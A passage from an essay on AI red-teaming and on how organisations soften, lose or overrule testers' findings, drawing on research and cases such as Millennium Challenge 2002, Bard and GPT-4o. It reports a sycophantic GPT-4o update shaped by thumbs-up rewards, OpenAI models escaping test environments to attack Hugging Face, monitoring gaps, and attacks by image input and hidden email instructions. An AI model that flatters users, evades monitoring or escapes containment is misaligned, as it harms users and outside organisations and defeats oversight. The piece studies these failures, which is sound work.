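Hiring more testers would not help much if they all tested the same parts of a model. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training. They end up attacking the parts that the developers have already thought about protecting, which he called the developers' "defense trap".

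Suppose developers have spent months training a model to refuse typed requests for help with crimes. A tester who eats lunch with them hears about this work and tries hundreds of typed requests in various disguises, but she may never think of writing the request in an image. Microsoft's red team tried this on a model that accepts images, and the model often complied with instructions that it refused as text. Finding this required a willingness to try another kind of input, but no special knowledge of the model's training.

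Distance from the developers is a problem too, since testers who know nothing about a system waste time on attacks that could never work. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, for example, that hiding instructions in an elaborate code makes little sense if the model is too small to decode it. The researcher's complaint is therefore best read as a warning about relying only on people close to the developers.

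The external expert who worked from the government's long word list faced a different restriction. His manager told the team to use their imaginations and to avoid attacks that people had already described online, because "the engineers would have fixed it already". Ren and colleagues see a wider pattern in which defenders who know the standard categories of attack in advance strengthen the system against them, and testers then come under pressure to produce something new.

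The manager's instruction would make sense if somebody had rerun the documented attacks and confirmed that they failed. Ren and colleagues mention no such check. Without one, the team was leaving out the attacks that real users were most likely to try, since anyone can copy them from a forum. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically refined ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a program for detecting fraudulent sites. The fraudsters had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. A repair can also introduce a new weakness, so even an attack that failed last month is worth trying again.

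### Users nobody met

Few of the testers had any contact with the people who would use the product. When asked whom they were protecting, one said "the teenagers whose psychological status can be impacted", and another said only consumers on her company's platform. One company brought users into its red team, but it picked unusually aggressive ones and asked them to cause disruption. Those users could show how a hostile person might abuse the system, but not how it might hurt somebody who trusted it.

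Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a user with no bad intent than when it reaches an attacker, yet they find that most safety research assumes an attacker. A tester who never meets ordinary users has trouble recognising harm to them, because it depends on what the user knows and how he reacts. For example, a ten-year-old learns a homework assistant's confident but wrong explanation of photosynthesis, which an adult tester passes over as a mistake. A product manager at a company that makes a school product told Ren and colleagues that the company usually called such content "not good" instead of "harmful", although it wanted its testers to look for it. A tester with a standard list of harms would have no reason to record such content.

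The harm to older people can come later still. An outsourced tester described a survey from which the company learned that older users who had received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. Any tester could record the false alert, but the greater danger may be that the same person ignores a true flood warning six months later, which a test that ends with the chatbot's answer cannot detect.

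The dataset makers seldom asked which users a harm would affect. They also overlooked young and older people, and so did the evaluation. Most participants trusted human judges more than software, but they rarely had criteria for choosing the judges. One participant described his judges as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. People with that background may not know how a frightened teenager would react to an answer.

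Distressed users are the hardest for testers to imitate. Microsoft's testers have held long conversations with chatbots while playing someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended self-harm. They were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. This is much better than checking for banned words, but a calm employee playing a role will probably stop when the script ends, while someone in real distress may carry on all night. Distressed users also turn to products that weren't designed for them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition, which found that almost half had used the models for mental health support.

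Expert advice can't fully replace contact with users either. An engineer at a company building an AI therapy product told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped guide the AI's training and supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but people often felt confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them. Some users became impatient, and long questionnaires could make them anxious. The team shortened the questionnaires as a result.

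His team could learn this because real users took part in its tests. When a user showed signs of distress, the team first offered a face-to-face conversation and then arranged for a counsellor from a partner institution to follow up. In more serious cases, the team did not leave the person with only the AI. "We see this as our duty because users are helping us test the system," he said. The company was unusually well placed to do this because its product dealt with distress and it already worked with counsellors. A maker of general-purpose chatbots would first have to find counsellors, and would need a manager willing to pay for them before anyone had reported a harm.

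## How findings are discouraged, softened or lost on the way up

A red team with enough time, staff and freedom to find a serious fault still has to get the news to somebody who can delay the launch. Some managers try to influence the result during the test. Afterwards, every manager who handles the report can reword it or withhold it.

### Letting the blue team win

An outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that his boss had implied at the start of a test that the red team should not be too harsh on the blue team. The tester took this as a kind of warning. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

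When testers grade the defenders on how well they respond to attacks, the test becomes a contest, and every finding counts against a colleague as well as the product. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of grading often leads to distrust and blame-shifting. So a boss who asks for a gentle test may want peace in the office more than an early launch. This tester worked for an outsourcing firm, and his boss may also have been thinking of the next contract, though the paper does not explain what trouble the boss had in mind.

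Hints are hard to study because they leave no record. If a tester eases off after a hint, the report will look much like one from a tester who searched hard and found little.

The leaders of the contractors who paused the weather sensors were friendly at first. Early in the test, the team produced fake weather disasters with some entertaining touches. These were arguably a finding too, but they caused the leaders no trouble, and those who reviewed them thought they might work as social media promotion and bring traffic to the product. The leaders' mood changed after the team reached the backend and exposed a weakness that the defenders could not fix. They gave a plain order to stop, and various leaders later told the testers that their approach was "unsustainable".

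Ren and colleagues call these people leadership in one place and clients in another. If they worked for the client, they already had the finding and were refusing to pay for more. If they were the contractor's own managers, they may have been trying to keep the client from hearing anything worse.

The fashion-app engineer's running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides is weaker evidence, because a red team is supposed to provide some opposition. Her team tested the app with floods of simulated users, tricky questions and weak networks, and the early results fell short of Apple's requirements. A hint from a boss has less effect when an outsider will check the work, and here Apple would have rejected the app even if the product director had won an argument with the testers.

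### Millennium Challenge 2002

Armed forces had this problem long before AI companies did. When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a war game, they lost several aircraft carriers in the game. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the senior officers who had planned the battle. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

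Millennium Challenge 2002, the American war game that the Defense Science Board criticised for leaving no room for free play, is much better documented. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red. He sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights, so that the American side, Blue, had no radio traffic to intercept. Red then struck first, and nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes, according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

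Van Riper (2002) described what happened next in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon released in part in April 2024, eleven years after Jones asked for it. He wrote that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage, and that the exercise's control group then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. By his account, the group had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that Blue needed to continue.

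From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper no longer effectively commanded Red. The controllers told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers would turn the defences off. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location every day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

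The military responded to much of this. General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the war game, had said beforehand that it was free play and that Red could win. At a briefing that September he said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog essay that quotes the briefing at length, sets out the official case. According to the essay, the fleet was close to shore only because the real ships taking part had to keep to fixed lanes, clear of commercial traffic. Blue could not use its defensive systems there because in the simulation they fired on airliners and friendly ships. Another general added that a flaw in the models had kept the naval staff from learning of an attack that their commander knew was coming.

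These explanations are reasonable but limited. Van Riper's naval expert found one fault in the models that had hurt Blue, but correcting for it saved only one cruiser. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a better reason for restoring the fleet. If it had stayed sunk after the first day, Blue's forces would have been idle for the next 13 days. At a televised press conference (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002), he said he "absolutely" believed that nobody had rigged the game.

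The three reasons given for refusing Red's chemical weapons are less convincing. All may be true, but only the first concerns what an enemy would do. The exercise director told Van Riper that using them did not fit the character he was playing, although Van Riper wrote that the character was clearly ready to use them if Blue invaded. The controllers refused a second request because Blue's response would have required a higher security classification than the game had. Pace told reporters that the target was a real unit on the ground and that an attack would have interrupted its training.

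When a tester crashes a chatbot, it is often sensible to restart it so that everyone else can keep working, but the written result should still include the crash. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the event a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts so far. According to Jones, it described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper, by contrast, had judged how much each restriction had damaged the assessment, and he called several minor. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence, because Blue had fired 67 more missiles of one future type than the navy could have owned by then.

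Kernan received this report within days of the game's end, so nobody hid Van Riper's criticism from him. He overruled it, in the sense used here. The orders of 29 July, however, kept Red from discovering anything else, much as the halt in the weather project did.

### Why testers keep quiet

Van Riper, a retired general with a national reputation, took his complaint to the press. The weather tester was 22 and worked for a contractor. Keeping quiet can seem prudent to someone in that position, even when nobody has asked them to.

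Ali and colleagues use the term "individualization of risk" for what happens when a company announces that it cares about ethics but gives nobody the authority to stop a launch. The danger of objecting then falls on whichever employee objects. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to notice a problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower, and he realised that nothing protected him. He added that the people who have to tell a team to cancel a product are often too junior to make that decision.

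The incentives also favour keeping quiet. If a tester raises an alarm and is wrong, colleagues remember the delay. If she is right and the company fixes the fault, the harm never happens, and she has little to show for the delay. If she keeps quiet and users suffer, the blame will probably be spread over many people. Ali and colleagues found that technology companies tend to judge employees by their contribution to measures such as revenue or monthly users, and prevented harms rarely appear in those figures.

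Testers who might speak up with an executive's backing do not always get it. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team in holding up someone else's product, because people at the top had no incentive to do so. The outsourced tester whose boss hinted on the fifth day felt social pressure throughout internal tests from blue-team members, who usually outnumbered the red team.

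Employees from marginalised groups may face more risk when they report harms. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as a warning. One woman of colour said that some of the criticism she received at work reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums, and that she still had to answer it diplomatically. She also thought that people who had experienced discrimination were the most committed to this work. If she is right, the employees most likely to notice some harms also face the most risk when they report them.

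These are accounts of what people feared, and Ali and colleagues did not count how many employees had suffered for speaking up. A mistaken fear can still keep someone quiet, and that silence can mislead managers. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

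### The strain of the work

Testing can also wear people down until they have little energy left to argue. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teamers not only see disturbing material but also have to act like someone who wants it while they coax a model into producing more. The paper compares this with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and argues that companies should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. The comparison makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how many testers become ill.

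At the companies Ren and colleagues studied, testers mostly looked after one another. The weather tester said his company offered some guidance in meetings but otherwise left employees responsible for their own mental health. Some testers felt guilty about passing harmful material to colleagues. This could discourage reporting, since a tester who finds a cruel video may have to make a friend watch it to confirm the finding.

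Managers also decide who reviews the most disturbing material. The e-commerce company moved women onto AI-generated pornography, and the tester there remembered two men explaining why. The man who introduced her to the team, who had resigned before she joined, said that the images affected his sex life, and her manager said that the work could harm men's physical health. She did not mention anyone asking how it affected women. All new female red teamers were introduced to this work, and by the time of the interview only women did it.

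The division of labour also affected how the team discussed its results. The atmosphere was slightly uncomfortable when a man presented pornographic output to the other testers, and much more normal when a woman presented the same material. People could easily have concluded from this that women minded less. This account comes from one woman at one company, so it can't establish how common the practice is, but it suggests that the result of a complaint may depend on who makes it. Men who were uncomfortable were moved to other work, and a woman who saw this had little reason to expect the same treatment.

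### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when they have no boss to fear. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment in which students learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home. Some heard that the news waiting for him was good, and others that it was bad. When he arrived, the students with good news were much more likely to tell him what kind of news it was. Those with bad news more often told him only that he should call. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect.

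The students had not caused the bad news and would probably never see the man again, so neither guilt nor ambition can explain much of their behaviour. A red teamer's silence matters more than theirs did, because the man would learn everything when he phoned, while an executive may have no other way of finding out.

Moral criticism is especially awkward. Duran and colleagues draw on research into a "moral-mum effect", in which employees avoid calling a colleague's decision unethical because doing so embarrasses the colleague and breaks unwritten rules of office politeness. Junior employees find such criticism hardest to make. In the same body of research, however, employees trust their leaders more and object more readily when those leaders discuss ethics themselves.

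In a theoretical paper published in 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that reluctance to speak up can spread through a whole organisation. In their account, managers who fear criticism, and who believe that employees are self-interested and that dissent is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways of hearing from staff. Employees talk to one another and come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. In a 2003 study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees and found that 85 percent had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That figure is the share of employees who had ever felt this way in their working lives, not the share of concerns that go unspoken.

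Research on failing software projects is closer to AI testing. In one type of experiment, researchers ask people to imagine working on a troubled project and say whether they would report the problem. Park, Im and Keil (2008) varied who was at fault and how urgent the problem was, and both affected people's willingness to report. Role-playing can overstate that willingness, because participants don't risk a bad appraisal from a real boss.

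In a 2007 survey, Snow, Keil and Wallace asked software project managers about their real status reports. The managers biased their reports 60 percent of the time, and the bias was about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so roughly 40 percent of reports were too rosy and 20 percent too gloomy. Some managers exaggerate trouble, perhaps to get more time or to look good when things turn out well.

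A red teamer's finding often has to pass through the manager of the people who built the system. To pass it on, that manager has to admit to trouble in his own work, as a project manager does when he reports a failing project. The red teamer's own job ought to be easier, because the fault is in somebody else's work.

### What happens over four levels

Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers to reach the executive who decides on release, and each manager has an 80 percent chance of passing it on. Out of 100 warnings, about 80 would get past the first manager, 64 past the second, 51 past the third and 41 past the fourth. The executive would miss more than half of the warnings even though each manager passes on most of what he hears. For 90 percent to arrive, each manager would have to pass on more than 97 percent of the warnings he receives.

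The 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it at an AI company. The calculation also assumes the four decisions are independent, which they seldom are. If all four managers worry about the same launch date, a warning that gets past the first will probably get past the others. In the extreme case, 80 percent of warnings would arrive, but the missing 20 percent would be the ones that threatened the launch.

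Some filtering is necessary. If testers file 1,000 reports, ten of them serious, and an executive has time to read 20, picking at random gives her about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one serious report. Good managers remove duplicates and false alarms before the reports reach her. If four managers in turn each pass on 95 percent of the serious warnings they receive and 50 percent of the false alarms, she will receive 81 percent of the serious warnings and only 6 percent of the false alarms.

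But a company that filters badly can produce the same numbers. If managers readily pass on faults that are easy to fix and hesitate over faults that require a redesign, the executive will hear about 81 percent of the first kind and 6 percent of the second. She would see a steady stream of problems being reported and fixed, and might reasonably think the system was working.

The calculation also counts a warning as delivered no matter how much its wording has changed. In a hypothetical example, a tester writes that a hidden instruction in an email made the assistant show a malicious link in 30 of 50 attempts, and that no known fix would stop this completely. Her team leader reports that the assistant can show malicious links under some conditions. The next manager writes that some risk from hidden instructions remains and that engineers are working on it. The executive reads that security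 testing is complete and that the team is managing the known risks. Nobody has written anything false, but the executive doesn't know that the attack worked more often than it failed.

Advocates, as well as managers, soften findings. Several of the advocates that Duran and colleagues interviewed avoided the term "responsible AI" with product teams and talked about good design instead, and another assured a team that she was not there to block it. Some took a concern up the management chain one level at a time, winning support at each. One said that even sympathetic managers need something short and tangible, such as a single page or a few slides, before they can take an issue further. Another preferred presenting a target for reducing a problem to describing how bad it could have been.

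Mild language often works, and a mildly worded finding may do more good than a blunt one that nobody reads. But it may also get an equally mild response. If a tester describes the image generator's tendency to show bosses as men as an opportunity to improve variety, a product manager may put it on a list of improvements for next year. Blunt language can fail as well. When one advocate argued to an executive that customers cared about fairness, the executive kept hearing an accusation that the company's technology was racist, and rejected the premise of the work altogether.

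Warnings also disappear when managers change jobs. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his team had already tried. A tester in that position might have to explain an unresolved finding to each new boss, and any of them could quietly drop it.

### The Bard risk assessment

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is one of the few cases in which reporters have described what happened to an internal AI risk assessment. The New York Times reported in April that two reviewers had recommended against the release because they thought the safeguards were not ready. According to its sources, the head of their group then edited the assessment, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that she had overruled her team's assessment that Bard could cause harm.

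She disputed this account. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether the launch should proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

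If the newspapers' sources were right, the edits were suppression, because they kept senior leaders from seeing that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If the manager's account is right, she improved a flawed document and the leaders made their decision knowing the risks. Both accounts could be partly true, since she could have added risks to the document while deleting the recommendation to stop the launch. Outsiders can't settle this without comparing the reviewers' draft with the version the leaders received, and Google has published neither.

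The case doesn't fit the four-level calculation well. Only one manager stood between the reviewers and the senior leaders, and a single edit was enough to cause the dispute. Staff also raised warnings by other routes. Bloomberg reported that an employee had written in an internal message group that Bard was worse than useless and should not launch, and that nearly 7,000 people had viewed the message. With that many viewers, someone senior had very likely heard the objection. But an angry message is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from the people whose job was to assess the risk.

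### Challenger

A warning can also lose its force even when everyone passes it on faithfully. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Engineers had designed the joints assuming that the gas would not damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one. They ran tests, calculated that the ring could survive considerably more damage, noted that a second ring was behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought more erosion, which the engineers also analysed. Each time they accepted slightly more than before, and each successful flight seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan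 called this the normalisation of deviance.

NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, from the contractors up to headquarters. Headquarters did hear about the damaged rings, but as a known problem that the experts had studied and accepted. Vaughan argues that the reviews made the conclusion look firmer at each level, because senior officials saw shorter summaries with less of the engineers' uncertainty. Her explanation does not assume that anyone lied.

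The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting because the cold might stiffen the rings. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy because rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers discussed the matter privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the most senior launch officials about the argument. Vaughan explains that they considered it settled, and that the rules allowed them to settle it at their own level.

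The presidential commission that investigated the accident judged Thiokol's managers more harshly, concluding that they had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two explanations are compatible, since years of accepted damage had made the engineers' case harder to argue, and Thiokol, which wanted to please NASA, had a reason to drop it.

An AI company could drift in the same way with its image generator. Suppose the first version draws the boss as a man in 40 of 50 pictures, and the team records this as a known issue and launches. The second version does so in 43, and a manager describes this as similar to the last release. The third does so in 46. The testers report the right number every time. Anyone who compared the third version with the first would easily see the increase, but reviewers compare each version only with the one before it.

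## How the release decision weighs a finding

Suppose somebody does compare the three versions of the image generator, and the executive learns that it now shows the boss as a man in 46 of 50 pictures, up from 40. Nobody has hidden anything from her and she believes the figures, but she launches on Friday anyway. Her choice is easier to understand given what a delay would cost her company and who would bear the harm.

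### Who controls the time and money

In a technology company, a product manager typically runs a product's development and decides what its engineers work on. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that power lay with these managers because they bring together the people and money a product needs. One interviewee said that addressing a fairness problem might require a new dataset if the old one was faulty, people to relabel the data, or simply staff time for an evaluation. If the company had not set aside money for this work, ethics workers would try to persuade the product team to pay for it from the project budget, where it competed with everything else the team had promised.

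The refusals were often friendly. A woman who had worked at a large technology company said teams seemed open to her suggestions but told her they had no time before the launch. "No one was antagonistic to it," she said. Senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, so a product manager who agreed with her could still feel unable to help.

A vice-president could delay the launch but, as one former ethics worker in the study complained, may have no incentive to. She would have to explain the delay to her own boss that quarter, whereas if the launch goes ahead, a reorganisation may move her to another product before anything goes wrong.

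Some companies also want proof that their staff can't supply. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for evidence that the platform caused harm in real life, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems gave little help in looking for it. Without it, the company carried on as before.

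Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The share of recommendations that nobody carried out could be much lower.

### A worked example

A manager deciding whether to delay a launch should ignore money the company has already spent. Say a company has spent $80 million on a chatbot when its red team finds a serious fault. The repair will take two months and cost $6 million, and the company will lose $4 million in sales while it waits. The delay therefore costs $10 million, which the company can still avoid by launching now. The $80 million is gone whether the company launches now or in two months, so a manager who refuses to "waste" it by waiting is making a mistake.

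Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the fault will do harm costing $1 billion in total. Most of that would fall on users and other businesses, and the company would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. If it launches now, its expected loss (the average over many launches like this one) is 5 percent of $100 million, or $5 million. That is half the cost of the delay, so a company that cares only about its own money will launch. But the expected harm to everybody is 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is five times the cost of the delay.

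The decision changes if the company bears more of the harm. If its share is *s*, its expected loss in millions of dollars is 0.05 × 1,000 × *s*, or 50*s*, which exceeds 10 when *s* exceeds 0.2. So the company will delay if it bears more than a fifth of the harm, even though the fault and the repair are the same.

A company can't lose more than it owns, which limits how much of the harm it can bear. If this company were worth $150 million, it could not pay a fifth of a $1 billion loss, even if a court ordered it to.

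The share of the harm that the company bears also affects how sure testers have to be. A company that bears a tenth of the harm will delay a release only if the chance of harm is above 10 percent, but if it bore all of the harm, 1 percent would be enough. A tester who honestly estimates the chance at 5 percent won't get a delay, although she could get one by saying 15 percent. Managers know that testers have this reason to exaggerate, and some will discount her estimate whether or not it is honest.

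The example assumes that the repair removes the fault completely, but many repairs don't. If this one only halved the risk, waiting would save the company $2.5 million and everyone combined $25 million. The company would then choose to wait only if it bore more than two-fifths of the harm.

Managers usually know the launch date and have a sales forecast, but they can only guess at the chance of harm, and a forecast in dollars looks more solid than a guess. They can also misjudge the downsides of a fix. Ali and colleagues found product teams that expected any fairness fix to make their models less accurate. One man in trust and safety heard this often, but did not find that his suggestions reduced accuracy.

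### GPT-4o and the launch party

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into a single week. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet it. Employees complained about the short time. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

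The tests were the first big trial of OpenAI's preparedness framework, its procedure for checking whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. The company's definition of a catastrophe included hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that this was not the best way to do them. The team had spent weeks rehearsing and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

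The fallback was a good idea. If the company in the worked example had an older version ready, acting on the finding might cost it $3 million instead of $10 million. That is less than its expected loss of $5 million, so it would hold back the faulty version even though it bears only a tenth of the harm. But a fallback is useful only if somebody recognises an alarming result in time. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

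The newspaper's sources did not name a finding that OpenAI ignored, and many employees had expected the model to pass. The sources objected that leaders had set the date before there were any findings to weigh. The party itself mattered little, but once employees and customers expect a product on a certain day, a delay is more embarrassing and therefore harder to choose.

### From months to days

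OpenAI had promised to allow more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that the company now gave testers days instead of months. Eight people who had worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside described the change, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, said that GPT-4 had received six months of testing and the newer o3 only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

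OpenAI pointed to gains from automated testing, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He has a point, because a program can send a model more prompts in a day than a team of people could type in six months. The length of the testing period is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, although automation helps less when an outside biologist must read and judge the answers herself.

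The newspaper also complained that testers sometimes worked on a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model that OpenAI continued to develop. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company had also committed to giving models extra training in dangerous subjects, to see how much help a determined attacker could get from them. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older and less capable models. An executive could therefore read the whole test report without learning what the newest model could do after such training.

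### "The wrong call"

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described its decision to launch the update in more detail than companies usually give.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. But some of its expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch to see how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were not quite a red team, since their job was to judge the model's ordinary behaviour rather than to make it fail. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy.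 OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By its own account, the company knew its testers' opinion when it overruled them. That opinion was vague, and many careful managers would have relied on the numbers instead.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, though. The training for this update included a new reward for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also use thumbs-up ratings as one of their measures. If people tend to reward flattery, their ratings both trained the model to flatter and helped it pass the tests. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which was a good reason to listen to them.

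OpenAI's rules also gave some findings more weight than others. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and for confident false statements were used more to track progress. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. A tester could therefore expect evidence that the model would help a poisoner to count against a launch under the rules. If she disliked the model's manner, she had to persuade the company to set aside a successful A/B test.

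OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

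### Meta's chatbots in court

Companies rarely publish this kind of account, but a lawsuit can make some of the documents public. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has sued Meta for failing to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. Internal emails and messages in the case became public in January 2026. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, they indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

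If the chief executive did block curbs, he must have known that somebody wanted them, so he overruled them. It's less clear whether he saw the staff's full evidence or a summary. The documents also come from a filing by the attorney general, who has every reason to choose the most damaging ones.

The following month, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) described tests that another product had failed. The headline may make the result sound worse for Meta than it is, because the right time to find such a fault is before release. The result would count against Meta mainly if the company had then released the product without fixing it.

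Meta argued at the New Mexico trial that it can't guarantee children's safety. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* gives the defence as "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone." That answers the accusation of deceit, but a company could be honest with the public about its limits and still have overruled its safety staff on a fault it could have fixed.

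### Two emails about monitoring

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. According to the version in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Straits Times (2026), which ran the same story under the same headline, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report to it.

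The emails concerned how OpenAI monitored its tests, not a fault that a red team had found in a product. The order of events also doesn't prove that the executives could have prevented the attacks by heeding the emails. The extra monitoring would have had to cover the right tests and recognise the behaviour, and somebody would have had to stop the models in time.

With better monitoring, OpenAI would probably have learned sooner that its models had broken out a second time. Its staff did not realise this until Hugging Face disclosed in July that it had been hacked, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

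The executives did have a cost to consider. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot. The employees may have asked for something much cheaper, but the published account of their emails does not include a price.

The warning reached top executives in writing, and they overruled it. Their decision may also have suppressed later findings, because a company can't learn what goes wrong in tests it doesn't watch.

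### What researchers fear from management

By November, distrust of management had spread well beyond two employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

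An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

These are fears about what executives will do, so they are weaker evidence than an email in which executives have already refused something. The two sides also agree on more than the headline suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The employees doubt whether leaders who talk this way will accept the sacrifice when a particular launch is at stake.

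Some insiders want the most capable models to stay inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the models responsible had not been released. A company that weighs findings only before a public launch would not have weighed any about those models. The decision to let a model use tools in an internal test can also harm outsiders.

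### Findings that held back a release

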